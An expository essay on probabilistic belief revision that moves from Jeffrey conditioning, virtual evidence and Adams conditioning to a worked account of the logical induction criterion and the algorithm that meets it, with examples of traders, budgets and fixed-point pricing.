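Ordinary conditioning gives the same result in whatever order the agent learns things. Jeffrey conditioning need not. Suppose an agent is about to look at two cloths in dim light. Each is red or green, and she thinks that they are somewhat more likely to match than not. She looks at the right-hand cloth and moves her credence that it is red to 60 per cent. Then she looks at the left-hand cloth and does the same. Here are her credences, in per cent, along with what happens if she looks at them in the other order:

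| | Both red | Only left red | Only right red | Both green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Right set to 60 | 36 | 16 | 24 | 24 |
| Then left set to 60 | 41.5 | 18.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Left set to 60 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| Then right set to 60 | 41.5 | 20 | 18.5 | 20 |

Whichever cloth she looks at first ends up at 61.5 per cent and the other at 60. Because the cloths probably match, the first glance also raises the other cloth from 50 to 52 per cent. The second glance then raises that cloth only from 52 to 60, so setting a cloth to 60 per cent represents weaker evidence when it comes second.

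If the two glances are equally informative, the agent needs a way to describe a glance that does not depend on what she believed beforehand. Virtual evidence does this with a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the glance favours red over green. Moving from even odds to 60 per cent takes a ratio of 3:2. She multiplies every possibility in which the right-hand cloth is red by 3 and every other possibility by 2, then rescales them to sum to 100. This gives 36, 16, 24 and 24, as before. Doing the same for the left-hand cloth gives about 43, 19, 19 and 19, so she is now about 62 per cent sure that each cloth is red. Taking the glances in the other order would give the same result, because the order of multiplication does not matter.

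The evidence is "virtual" because the agent's probability space contains no event for it. She needs only the ratio, not a prior probability for having exactly this visual impression. Jeffrey recommended the method himself, and in *Decision* he gives a version of his rule that works with the factors by which probabilities change, so a person can use it without definite probabilities before or after the update.

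The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued for virtual evidence in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. To use Jeffrey conditioning, a person has to check that all the relevant conditional probabilities stay fixed, and the new probability she supplies must already reflect everything else she knows. Pearl thought it easier to judge whether a new piece of information is independent of the rest.

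This is useful for combining expert opinions. Demski imagines the owner of an artefact who wonders whether humans or ancient aliens made it, and starts with odds of 3:1 in favour of humans. A metallurgist reports that her test results are four times as likely if the metal is terrestrial. An anthropologist thinks the style is half as likely if humans made the artefact as if aliens did. Multiplying 3:1 by 4:1 and by 1:2 gives 6:1 for humans, and the owner does not have to understand either expert's methods. If the experts had stated only their final probabilities, she couldn't have combined them safely, since both might have been repeating the same rumour. But there is no formal test of independence for evidence that is not an event, so she still has to judge for herself whether the experts' evidence is independent.

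Virtual evidence can be shorthand for conditioning when someone can first identify what happened and then ask how likely it was. In one of Pearl's examples, a neighbour phones to report that a burglar alarm has gone off. The owner of the house could include the phone call in his probability space, condition on it, and reach the same credences as he would by using the likelihood ratio. A defender of conditioning may say that all virtual evidence is shorthand in this way. That is less convincing for the listener, who has only her sense of how strongly the voice suggests Gielgud, and for someone who has changed her mind after an hour's thought.

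### Changes in conditional belief

Sometimes a conditional probability is the first thing to change. Suppose a cricket fan gives rain a probability of 0.5. She thinks the chance of the match being cancelled is 0.6 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't, so her credence in a cancellation is 0.35. She then thinks about how badly the ground drains and raises the 0.6 to 0.8. Her credence in a cancellation should rise to 0.45, but her credence in rain should stay at 0.5, because the drainage doesn't affect the weather.

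She would be wrong to describe this as an ordinary Jeffrey update that raised her credence in "cancelled" from 0.35 to 0.45. Such an update would keep her probabilities conditional on a cancellation fixed and raise her credence in rain to about 0.55.

Bradley, in *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning*, argues that classical Bayesians have largely ignored changes of this kind, and that some of these changes are basic, meaning they cannot be reduced to conditioning on a fact. For one type, he offers a rule now known as Adams conditioning, after the philosopher Ernest Adams. The agent changes the probability of A given B without changing the probability of B or of any case where B is false. Within B, she rescales the probabilities of the cases where A is true and the cases where A is false to fit the new conditional probability.

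Adams conditioning is Jeffrey conditioning on a finer partition. In the fan's case the partition has three members: rain with a cancellation, rain without one, and no rain. The probability of the first rises from 0.3 to 0.4, that of the second falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and that of the third stays at 0.5. The probabilities conditional on each member stay the same.

Using a finer partition does not ensure that rigidity always holds. Bradley points out that a change in one belief can be a reason to change a conditional belief, and vice versa, in which case rigidity fails. He concludes that the forms of conditioning are tools in what Jeffrey called the art of judgment, not valid rules of inference.

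### Why every update can be a Jeffrey update

One can make the partition finer until each member describes a single possibility in full. Rigidity then holds automatically, because each member settles every claim. If the agent supposes that both cloths are red, for example, every claim about their colours is certainly true or certainly false, and a change of belief cannot alter that. With finitely many possibilities, any change of belief is therefore a Jeffrey update on the finest partition, provided that it does not raise any probability from zero.

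Suppose the agent with the two cloths has not looked at them yet, but reflects that the tailor who owned them is unlikely to have bought the same colour twice. Her credences go from 30, 20, 20 and 30 per cent to 10, 40, 40 and 10 per cent. Each cloth is still 50 per cent likely to be red, so a Jeffrey update on the colour of one cloth would not have changed her credences. But a Jeffrey update on all four possibilities gives the new credences, and so does virtual evidence with likelihoods in the ratio 1:6:6:1. Neither update can raise a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

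This representation does not explain why the agent changed her mind. The likelihoods are found by dividing her new credences by her old ones, so one must already know the new credences. Jeffrey wrote that using the finest partition "is simply to start over from scratch". A reader suggested to Demski that one could treat each piece of virtual evidence as an event and condition on it. Demski agreed that this was possible, but replied that it adjusts the formalism so that Bayes' rule is true of the update, whereas a conditioner is supposed to use Bayes' rule to *find* the update.

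Skyrms describes another way to restore conditioning. If people can also trade tickets on what tomorrow's credences will be, coherence requires the agent to condition on propositions about those credences. He notes that these propositions are nothing like the reports of sensation that C. I. Lewis had in mind. The agent who reflected on the tailor could condition on "my credences are now 10, 40, 40 and 10", but only after doing the thinking that produced them.

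### The missing procedure

Jeffrey's theory still constrains an agent's beliefs over time, because present credences must equal expected future credences. Skyrms explains that if credences satisfy this rule forever, a theorem about such sequences implies that they will converge. The result requires some technical assumptions about infinite collections of bets, and it holds only with probability 1 according to the agent's own credences.

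Demski describes an agent who is certain that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, thinks the two equally likely, and conditions on each toss. The coin is actually fair, so the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, and each time her credences return to one half. The next toss then moves them to one third and two thirds. Her credences never settle, which is compatible with her being coherent because she gave probability zero to the coin behaving like this. Demski thinks that a rational agent's credences should settle even here, since a bookmaker could keep buying tickets from her when her credence was low and selling them back when it was high.

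None of these constraints determines what an agent should believe next. Jeffrey mentions a case in which logic forces a change. Suppose someone gives A probability 0.3 and B probability 0.8. Because these add up to 1.1, her credence in "A and B" must be at least 0.1. If she discovers that A and B are logically incompatible, "A and B" must have probability zero, so she has to change at least one of her original probabilities. Coherence doesn't determine which one to change or by how much, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't cover how she made the discovery.

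The defender of conditioning in Demski's dialogue demands a constructive account of Jeffrey's updates and argues that Jeffrey cannot give one without giving up fluid updates. An agent who follows a formula can predict what she will do, and the Dutch book argument requires predictable updates to be rigid. Any procedure Jeffrey could write down would therefore be conditioning, or at most Jeffrey conditioning, and only people who do not know what they are doing could make fluid updates. Jeffrey's character replies that a theory can give useful advice without a strict formula, and that people often cannot explain why they changed their minds. This does not satisfy the defender, because he wants to design a reasoner.

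Demski himself replies that knowing a procedure is not the same as knowing its results. An agent might decide to spend an hour testing whether a large number is prime and to set her credence according to what she finds. She can't tell whether her credence will end up at 0.01 or 0.99 without doing the hour's work, and she can't plan in detail how her other mathematical beliefs will respond. Her updates are unpredictable to her even though a definite rule produces them. Demski says he can hardly imagine being interested in fluid updates without logical uncertainty, and he is impressed that Jeffrey arrived at them another way.

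The reply depends on who is betting against her. A reader of Demski's essay pointed out that a bookmaker with a much larger computer could run her procedure ahead of her, predict her future credences, and bet accordingly. Demski answered that only bookmakers whose strategies can be computed efficiently should count. Jeffrey's theory has no such restriction. Under his theory, losing to a bookmaker who knows something she doesn't is no sign of irrationality. But the bookmaker with the larger computer may only have worked out more consequences of what she knows, and coherence requires her to know those already.

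## The view that updates must resist efficient betting strategies

Garrabrant and colleagues allow an agent to lose money to a bookmaker with a larger computer than hers, but they require that no betting strategy a computer can work out quickly should make unlimited profits at her prices while taking limited risk. This requirement is the logical induction criterion, and an agent whose probabilities meet it is a logical inductor.

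The criterion applies to the agent's entire infinite sequence of daily probabilities, not to any single change. It does not mention conditioning or require her probabilities on a given day to be coherent. Stating it exactly requires specifying what her prices are, how she receives proofs, who may bet against her, and how to tell whether a bettor is winning when many of the sentences he bet on are still unsettled.

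### Prices and proofs

Each day the agent assigns a price between 0 and 1 to every sentence in her language. A market is the sequence of these price lists, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, then on day n she will buy or sell any number of $1 tickets on φ at 75 cents each. The prices must be rational numbers that a computer can calculate, but there are no other conditions. She may price both φ and its denial at 90 cents, even though she would lose money by buying both tickets.

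Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Each day the agent fills in one column with her beliefs. This separates what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of sixteen ones is. An agent who notices that such a sum is even exactly when the number of ones is even can program her computer to fill in as many of those rows as time allows. If she finds a new result about the gaps between primes, she may revise her price for the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

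Proofs reach her through a deductive process, a computable procedure that gives her a finite set of sentences, Dₙ, on each day n. Each set includes all the sentences from earlier days. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A computer can find these theorems by checking every string up to that length, and every theorem appears on some day. The process can also be imagined as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

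The deductive process is the closest thing this theory has to learning a proposition with certainty. But the agent may change a price on a day when no relevant theorem has appeared, and the definition doesn't require her to have a reason.

A ticket's value is uncertain until a proof arrives, so the theory assigns it a value in each of many imagined worlds. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. A sentence that begins "for every number" or "there is a number" counts as a single unit, much as "T implies E" did for Garber. Some worlds that are plausible early on are therefore mathematically absurd, such as those in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8. These worlds stop being plausible once the process reveals theorems that connect the units.

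A stricter standard would exclude the absurd worlds from the start, but no computer could apply it, because there is no general test for whether a set of sentences contradicts arithmetic. A computer can apply the looser standard to any finite collection of sentences by trying each combination of truth values and checking whether it fits with Dₙ.

### Traders and their net worth

A trader is a program that bets against the agent. Each day it takes the date as input and outputs instructions for its orders, which may refer to any price up to and including that day's. The agent has to accept the orders because she has offered to trade at her own prices.

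The order 3φ − 2ψ means "buy three tickets on φ and sell two on ψ". If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, the order costs $1.20 − $0.60, or 60 cents, and the trader's position is −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. In general, an order on day n has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁ × (φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ × (φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ))

Each bracket stands for one ticket minus its price, and each ξ is the number of tickets, which is negative for a sale. Each ξ can be a fixed number or a formula. A trader builds these formulas from prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing 1 by a quantity that is never less than 1.

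For example, a trader can compare the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which is true in exactly the same plausible worlds. He buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in an amount equal to the gap between their prices. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, he buys a tenth of a ticket on φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a ticket on "not not φ" for 5. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, and he keeps 1 cent. If the gap never closes, he earns a cent every day at no risk. The agent can have incoherent prices on any one day, but she will keep losing money if she doesn't correct an incoherence that a trader can find.

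Most orders carry some risk. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who understands basic arithmetic and distrusts the agent's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He buys four tickets on "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three on "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one on Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. Altogether he pays $2.47. His net worth in a world is his cash, plus $1 for each ticket he holds on a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for each such ticket he has sold. In dollars:

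| | "1+1=2" true, Goldbach true | "1+1=2" true, Goldbach false | "1+1=2" false, Goldbach true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | −2.47 | −2.47 | −2.47 | −2.47 |
| Four tickets bought on "1+1=2" | +4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three tickets sold on "1+1≠2" | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| One ticket sold on Goldbach | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Net worth | +0.53 | +1.53 | −6.47 | −5.47 |

If the deductive process has not yet proved that 1+1=2, all four columns are plausible and the trader might be down by $6.47. Once it proves the theorem, the two columns on the right are ruled out, and the trader is ahead by at least 53 cents whether Goldbach's conjecture is true or false.

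### Exploitation

Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be a trader's net worth in world W, counting all his orders up to day n. He exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, W is any world plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound means that there is some sum, perhaps $100, such that he is never down by more than that on any day in any world plausible at the time. The lack of an upper bound means that, for any sum one cares to name, on some day there is a plausible world in which he has made more.

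The lower bound excludes gamblers who double their stake after every loss. Such a gambler recovers all his losses with his first win, but there is no limit to how much he may lose before then. The agent is therefore not at fault if this gambler ends up ahead.

In the simplest case of exploitation, the agent prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Suppose the theorem appears on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, and in the plausible worlds where 1+1 is not 2 his tickets are worthless, so the most he can ever be down is $49.50. On day 100 those worlds are no longer plausible, and his hundred tickets, which cost him $50, are worth $100. From then on the agent sells him a ticket worth $1 for 50 cents every day. By day 1,000 he is $500 ahead, and his gains keep growing without limit.

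If she raised her price to $1 on day 1,000, he would keep his winnings of about $500 but would not have exploited her, because the criterion permits any finite loss, however large or foolish. She would violate the criterion if she moved to 99 cents and stayed there, because she would lose a cent a day forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent pays out $1 on a ticket when the deductive process reveals its sentence. But a trader can also exploit her with tickets that never pay out. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents and ten on ψ at 30 cents, so his position is −5 + 10φ + 10ψ. If neither sentence is true, he has lost $5. Once the process reveals "φ or ψ", no plausible world makes both false. He is then ahead by $5 in the worlds where one is true and by $15 where both are, even though neither will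 ever be proved. If the agent keeps her prices there, he can repeat the trade every day and gain at least another $5 each time.

The addition rule for probabilities applies even to sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove, because every plausible world makes each sentence either true or false. The intuitionist whom Skyrms mentions would probably object to that assumption.

In one respect the criterion is stricter than the classical argument, because a trader can exploit a market without any guarantee of profit, whereas a Dutch book must profit in every possible case. Suppose the agent's price for φ keeps falling, and a trader buys one ticket at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5, and so on. He never spends more than $1 in total. If arithmetic cannot refute φ, there are always plausible worlds in which it is true, and in those worlds his wealth grows without limit, so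 he has exploited the agent even if he is never paid.

### A sentence about its own price

A trader's orders may depend on the day's prices, and an agent who wants to avoid losses will set those prices with the trader's orders in mind. This circularity can cause trouble, as Garrabrant and colleagues show with the sentence "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents". One can write such a sentence in arithmetic, by a method that goes back to Gödel, because the market is computable and arithmetic can express claims about a program's output. Each day n has its own sentence χₙ, which is true if and only if its price that day, Pₙ(χₙ), is below 0.5.

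Suppose a trader could follow the rule "buy one ticket if the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sell one". At 49 cents he buys, the sentence is true, and he makes 51 cents. At 50 cents he sells, the sentence is false, and he makes 50 cents. There is no clearing price, a price at which he neither buys nor sells, so the agent loses at least 50 cents on the sentence whatever price she sets.

The trouble is that his order jumps from buying a whole ticket just below 50 cents to selling one at 50. The definition of a trader therefore allows only orders that vary continuously with prices. He can still come close to the forbidden rule, for example by buying one ticket at 49 cents or less, selling one at 51 cents or more, and in between buying 50 − c tickets when the price is c cents. At 49.5 cents he buys half a ticket, and at 50 cents he does nothing.

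The same is true of any continuous order. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, he does neither at some price in between. When he trades in many sentences at once and each order depends on several prices, finding suitable prices requires a more powerful theorem, and the algorithm that produces a logical inductor relies on such a theorem.

The continuity requirement limits traders only slightly. In the discussion below Yuan's article, Oscar Cunningham imagines a bookmaker who wants to bet on a statement when its probability is above 60 per cent and against it otherwise. The bookmaker has to shift gradually from one bet to the other over an interval around 60 per cent, but he can make that interval as narrow as he likes. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity to mean that the trader can see prices to only finitely many decimal places.

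As n grows, a logical inductor's price for χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents. Suppose the price were below 49 cents on infinitely many days. The sentence is true on all those days, so a trader could buy a ticket on one of them, wait until the deductive process confirms the sentence, and then buy the next. The trader would make at least 51 cents each time with less than 50 cents at risk, and so would exploit the market. If the price were above 51 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could exploit the market by selling instead. The same argument works for any margin around 50 cents, however small.

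If the threshold in the sentence is 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to having a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that "you will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent at ten o'clock tomorrow". If you become almost certain that the claim is true, your probability is too high for it to be true, and if you become fairly confident that it is false, your probability is low enough to make it true. You end up so close to 80 per cent that you cannot tell whether the scanner will find you above or below it. A logical inductor's price is likewise so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on. To such a trader, the price looks 80 per cent likely to be just below the threshold, because if it looked likelier than that, the trader would buy.

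### How much a bookmaker may know

Only efficiently computable traders count. A trader is efficiently computable if some program produces its instructions for day n in a number of steps that is polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵, but not 2ⁿ. The program may run longer each day, but not long enough to check every possible proof of n characters.

The sentences χₙ show why the criterion must limit traders' computing time. A trader with unlimited time could run the agent's own procedure to find Pₙ(χₙ), and so know whether χₙ is true before placing his order. He could then buy or sell one ticket and make at least 50 cents. Continuity does not stop him, because he fixes his order in advance and it does not respond to the price. If he waits for each bet to be settled before making the next, his risk is limited but his profit is not. Every agent with computable prices therefore loses without limit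 to some computable trader, so no computable agent could meet the criterion if it covered all such traders. A logical inductor's prices must also take longer than polynomial time to compute, or an efficient trader could exploit them in the same way.

The time limit does not exclude a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the agent lacks, because a program can have the fact built in. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, some efficient trader buys a ticket on that sentence at 10 cents every day from the start and makes 90 cents on each. On the classical argument, one such ticket is enough to show that the agent is irrational. Under the logical induction criterion, the trader's profits are harmless if she raises her price to $1 when the proof appears, because they then stop. The criterion therefore weakens the Dutch book argument in two ways, by excluding bookmakers who need too long to find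 their bets and by allowing profits that stop.

The choice of polynomial time is partly a matter of convenience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, calls it "not crucial to the definition". If only traders who finish within about n² steps counted, an agent could meet the standard with less computation, but she might miss patterns that a slower trader would have exploited. Different limits thus give different standards of rationality. This may disappoint someone who hoped for a single standard, but it is hard to see how a theory of limited reasoners could avoid choosing a limit.

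The idea of weakening the Dutch book is much older. Savage complained that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply with the theory of probability, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking (2012) takes up this complaint in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 paper. He proposes that a set of bets counts against an agent only if it loses in every case she has not yet ruled out. If she hasn't computed the digit, she may price "it is a 7" at 10 cents, because as far as she knows the bookmaker could lose.

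Plausible worlds play much the same role as Hacking's open possibilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their approach as similar in spirit to his, though they find his methods unsatisfactory. One weakness of his condition is that it barely constrains an agent who has proved very little. She could price "the nth digit is a 9" at 99 cents for every remote digit, and no set of bets would be certain to beat her as long as she had not computed any of those digits. A logical inductor cannot keep pricing this way, because a trader could sell it one ticket at a time, waiting for the deductive process to settle each ticket before selling the next. If about one digit in ten is a 9, the trader would make an average of 89 cents a ticket without knowing any digit in advance.

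This standard is demanding, but it can be met. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process, whatever order its theorems come in, there is a computable market that no efficient trader can exploit.

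## How the algorithm sets each day's probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists by giving an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm simulates the efficient traders, combines their orders into one, and looks for prices at which the combined order would gain almost nothing. It can do this because traders supply their orders as formulas, which let the algorithm work out how they would respond to any prices before it chooses them.

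### Listing the traders

The algorithm needs a list that includes every efficient trader. To make one, it lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, such as n² + 3, and uses the polynomial as the program's time limit. It needs these limits because no general test can determine whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so it can't just test programs and remove the slow ones. On day n, it runs the kth program for as many steps as the kth polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid set of orders by then, those are the kth trader's orders for the day. Otherwise, the kth trader orders nothing.

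This list contains only efficient traders, and it contains all of them, because some polynomial bounds each one's running time. Many appear more than once, which does no harm.

The list of traders is infinite, so the algorithm starts them one at a time, the kth on day k. On day n, it simulates only the first n traders. Each trader misses only finitely many days, so any trader that could have exploited the market by trading from the first day can still exploit it.

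### Limiting what a trader can lose

Some of these traders risk unlimited losses. If the algorithm added everyone's orders together, those losses could hide another trader's unlimited profits. It therefore gives each trader an allowance of b dollars and scales down the trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.

Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁) be the trader's net worth in world W before it trades on day n. If this net worth was −b or lower on any earlier day, in any world plausible on that day, the trader may place no more orders. Otherwise its order for day n becomes

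Tₙ × min over W of 1 / max(1, −W(Tₙ) / (b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁)))

where the minimum covers every world plausible on day n. The quantity b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁) is the money the trader has left in world W, and −W(Tₙ) is what the new order would lose there. If the trader can afford that loss in every plausible world, the multiplier is 1 and the order goes through unchanged. If it can't, the multiplier is the fraction of the order that it can afford in the worst case.

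Suppose the gambler who doubles the stake after every loss has an allowance of $10. After losing $1, $2 and $4, the gambler has $3 left and wants to spend $8 on tickets that are worthless in some plausible world. The multiplier is 3/8, so the order shrinks to $3. The gambler can place no more orders after this one, even if the tickets turn out to be worth something, because the full $8 order would have left a loss of $15 in some plausible world.

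Tickets on unsettled sentences tie up money. Suppose a trader with an allowance of $1 has spent 60 cents on a ticket on φ. It has 40 cents in the worlds where φ is false and $1.40 in the worlds where φ is true. If an unrelated sentence costs 50 cents, the trader can buy at most 0.8 of a ticket on it. It can buy up to 2.8 tickets on "not φ" at the same price, because those lose money only in the worlds where it has $1.40. If the deductive process proves φ before the trader buys anything else, the trader has $1.40 to bet on any sentence, so it can buy 2.8 tickets on the unrelated one.

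A proof of one sentence can therefore let a trader bet more on another. It can't reduce how much the trader may bet, because a new theorem only removes plausible worlds, and removing worlds never makes the worst remaining one worse for the trader. A trader uses up its allowance when it places a bet that might lose, not when the loss is confirmed.

A computer can apply the rule because the trader has traded only finitely many sentences, which can be true or false in only finitely many ways. The scaled-down order still varies continuously with the day's prices.

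The rule doesn't change a trader's orders if the trader's net worth stays above −b in every plausible world. Any trader that exploits the market can lose only a limited amount, so if its allowance b is large enough, it can place all its usual orders and make the same unlimited profits.

### Adding the traders together

The algorithm has no way of knowing how large an allowance a given trader needs. It therefore makes a copy of each trader for every allowance of a whole number of dollars, and gives the copies smaller and smaller weights. If Bₙ(k, b) is the kth trader's order on day n with an allowance of b dollars, the combined order is

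Fₙ = Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × Bₙ(k, b)

The first trader's $1 copy has a weight of 1/4 and its $2 copy a weight of 1/8. Garrabrant and colleagues call the combined trader the trading firm. The algorithm can reduce the sum to finitely many terms because only the first n traders are active on day n, and it can calculate a limit on how much each of them could have lost by then. All copies of a trader with allowances above that limit place the same orders, so the algorithm can treat them as one.

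The firm can never be down by more than $2. The kth trader's copy with allowance b can lose at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars after weighting, and these amounts add up to $2 across all copies of all traders.

If any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, because one of that trader's copies has a large enough allowance to make unlimited profits. Even if that copy's weight is tiny, an unlimited profit multiplied by a fixed positive weight is still unlimited, and the other copies can reduce the firm's total by at most $2. The algorithm therefore only has to prevent the firm from exploiting the market.

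### Finding the prices

As an illustration, suppose that only two traders deal in φ and that neither is close to its limit. At price p, a buyer orders 0.8 − p tickets and a seller offers p − 0.3, after weighting. The firm's net order is

(0.8 − p) − (p − 0.3) = 1.1 − 2p

This is zero when p is 0.55. At 55 cents the buyer buys a quarter of a ticket and the seller sells a quarter, so the firm as a whole gains nothing whether φ is true or false.

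In general, the firm trades in many sentences, and its order for one may depend on the prices of others, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together. To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that applies to every sentence the firm trades:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + number of tickets on φ the firm orders at the old prices))

The adjustment adds the number of tickets the firm wants to buy to the price, or subtracts the number it wants to sell, and keeps the result between $0 and $1. "Logical Induction" admits that adding a number of tickets to a price is odd, but the method works.

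The prices of m sentences can be pictured as a point in an m-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The adjustment moves each point of the cube to a point in the same cube, and it does so continuously because the traders' orders are continuous. A theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer says that every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. At the prices this point represents, there are three possibilities for each sentence:

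- The firm wants to buy tickets. The price must already be $1, or the adjustment would have raised it, and nobody can profit by paying $1 for a ticket that is worth at most $1.
- The firm wants to sell tickets. The price must already be 0, and nobody can profit by giving tickets away.
- The firm wants neither, so it gains and loses nothing.

The firm's order therefore makes no profit in any world.

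Brouwer's theorem guarantees that these prices exist but doesn't show how to find them, and repeating the adjustment may not reach them. In the illustration, a price that starts at 40 cents alternates between 40 and 70 forever. The algorithm instead searches through every finite list of rational prices until it reaches one at which the firm's order for day n cannot gain more than 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Prices close enough to the fixed point pass this test, so the search must end.

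The test gets stricter every day. If the price in the illustration were 54 cents, the firm would buy 0.02 of a ticket and stand to gain 0.92 cents. That gain would pass on day 6, when the limit is about 1.56 cents, but not on day 7, when it is about 0.78 cents.

Some of the prices carry little information. A sentence that the firm doesn't trade gets a price of 0, and so does its denial if the firm doesn't trade that either. There may also be several acceptable sets of prices. If the only trader in a sentence orders p − 0.5 tickets, and so buys more as the price goes up, then 0, 50 cents and $1 all pass the test. The algorithm takes whichever it reaches first, so the probability can depend on the search order.

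### Why no trader can exploit these prices

On each day n, the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, so its total gain is always less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. The firm therefore does not exploit the market. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too, so no efficient trader does.

The argument also limits how much each trader can win. If a copy of the kth trader with allowance b is ahead by X dollars in some plausible world, the firm's net worth there is at least 2^(−k−b) × X − 2. That net worth must be less than 1, so X is less than 3 × 2^(k+b). For the tenth trader with an allowance of $5, the limit is $98,304. So the prices can be badly wrong for a long time about a pattern that only traders far down the list exploit.

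The search for prices checks the firm's gains in every world, including worlds that contradict what the deductive process has proved, so it doesn't use theorems. Theorems affect prices through the budget rule, which ignores worlds that are no longer plausible. They can also affect prices through traders, who can run the deductive process themselves, though they may fall some days behind if it is slow.

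The plausible worlds also bring in classical logic. *Market Logic I*, an essay from November 2025, points out that logical induction therefore assumes classical logic without justifying it. The essay reports that Eisenstat has worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, in which the prices of a sentence and its denial need not add up to $1.

### Two updates, step by step

Suppose the seller in the illustration also deals in other sentences. It has been selling tickets below $1 on sentences that the deductive process has already proved, so it is certain to lose money on them. When these losses reach $1, the budget rule excludes its $1 copy. The copies with allowances of $1, $2, $3 and so on have 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the seller's total weight, so it has now lost half. If the remaining copies can still afford their full orders, the price of φ must satisfy

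0.8 − p = ½ × (p − 0.3)

This gives a price of about 0.63, up from 0.55, although there is no new theorem about φ and both traders are using the same formulas as before. The only difference is that the seller has less influence because it did badly elsewhere.

The seller's losses on other sentences count against its orders for φ, even though poor trading in one part of mathematics is only weak evidence of poor trading in another. But the list of traders also includes one that places only the seller's orders for φ and has its own allowances. If those orders are good, the market does not lose them permanently, although this second trader may come much later in the list and have a much smaller weight.

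Suppose instead that the deductive process proves φ while the price is still 55 cents and both traders have their full weight. The algorithm has no step that sets the price to $1, so if the two traders keep using the same formulas and nobody else trades in φ, the price stays at 55 cents.

But suppose a third trader has been waiting for a proof, and now orders 1 − p tickets. Setting the total of the three orders to zero gives a price of 70 cents:

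(0.8 − p) + (0.3 − p) + (1 − p) = 0

At this price, the seller sells 0.4 of a ticket and loses 12 cents every day, after weighting. The budget rule excludes the seller's copies one after another, and the price rises towards 90 cents. The original buyer sells whenever the price is above 80 cents, so it now starts to lose money too. Eventually the budget rule begins to exclude its copies as well, and the price moves towards $1.

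An agent who conditioned on φ would have moved its price to $1 immediately. *Market Logic I* describes a simplified market that can do this. Its market-maker may learn a ticket's value from outside the market, and must then keep the price there. The essay notes that a rich enough trader could do the same from inside the market by countering every order that would move the price. In this picture, learning a proposition with certainty is like having a trader with unlimited money who bets on it. The traders in the full algorithm have small weights and limited allowances, so a proof may take much longer to have its full effect.

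### What can move a price

In the algorithm, a price can change from one day to the next for several reasons:

- **New theorems.** These remove plausible worlds. A trader whose bets looked risky may then have more money to spend, and traders that watch for proofs may place new orders.
- **Changes in traders' budgets.** A trader may run up losses, as the seller did, or tie up its allowance in tickets on sentences that remain unsettled.
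- **Newly admitted traders.** If a newcomer orders 0.2 × (1 − p) tickets on φ, the price in the original illustration goes from 55 to 59 cents.
- **Longer calculations by the traders.** A trader generally has more computing time each day. If the buyer finishes a calculation and changes its order from 0.8 − p to 0.95 − p, the price goes from 55 to 62.5 cents.

These changes can spread, because a trader's orders for one sentence may depend on the prices of others. The algorithm's search order may also cause it to move from one acceptable set of prices to another.

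A new trader can respond to facts that the market has had for years, which is relevant to the case of Einstein and Mercury. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence in a weak sense. The inductors get better at finding patterns in what they have already seen, but they "invent" theories by going through every efficient method of detecting patterns. This explains how a new method can enter the market, but it is not much like how Einstein found his theory.

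New theorems are the cause that conditioning can represent best. An agent who had given a theorem a probability below 1 could condition on it once it was proved, as Garber's scientist does. But the algorithm does not calculate its new prices this way, and on a given day they may differ from what conditioning would have given.

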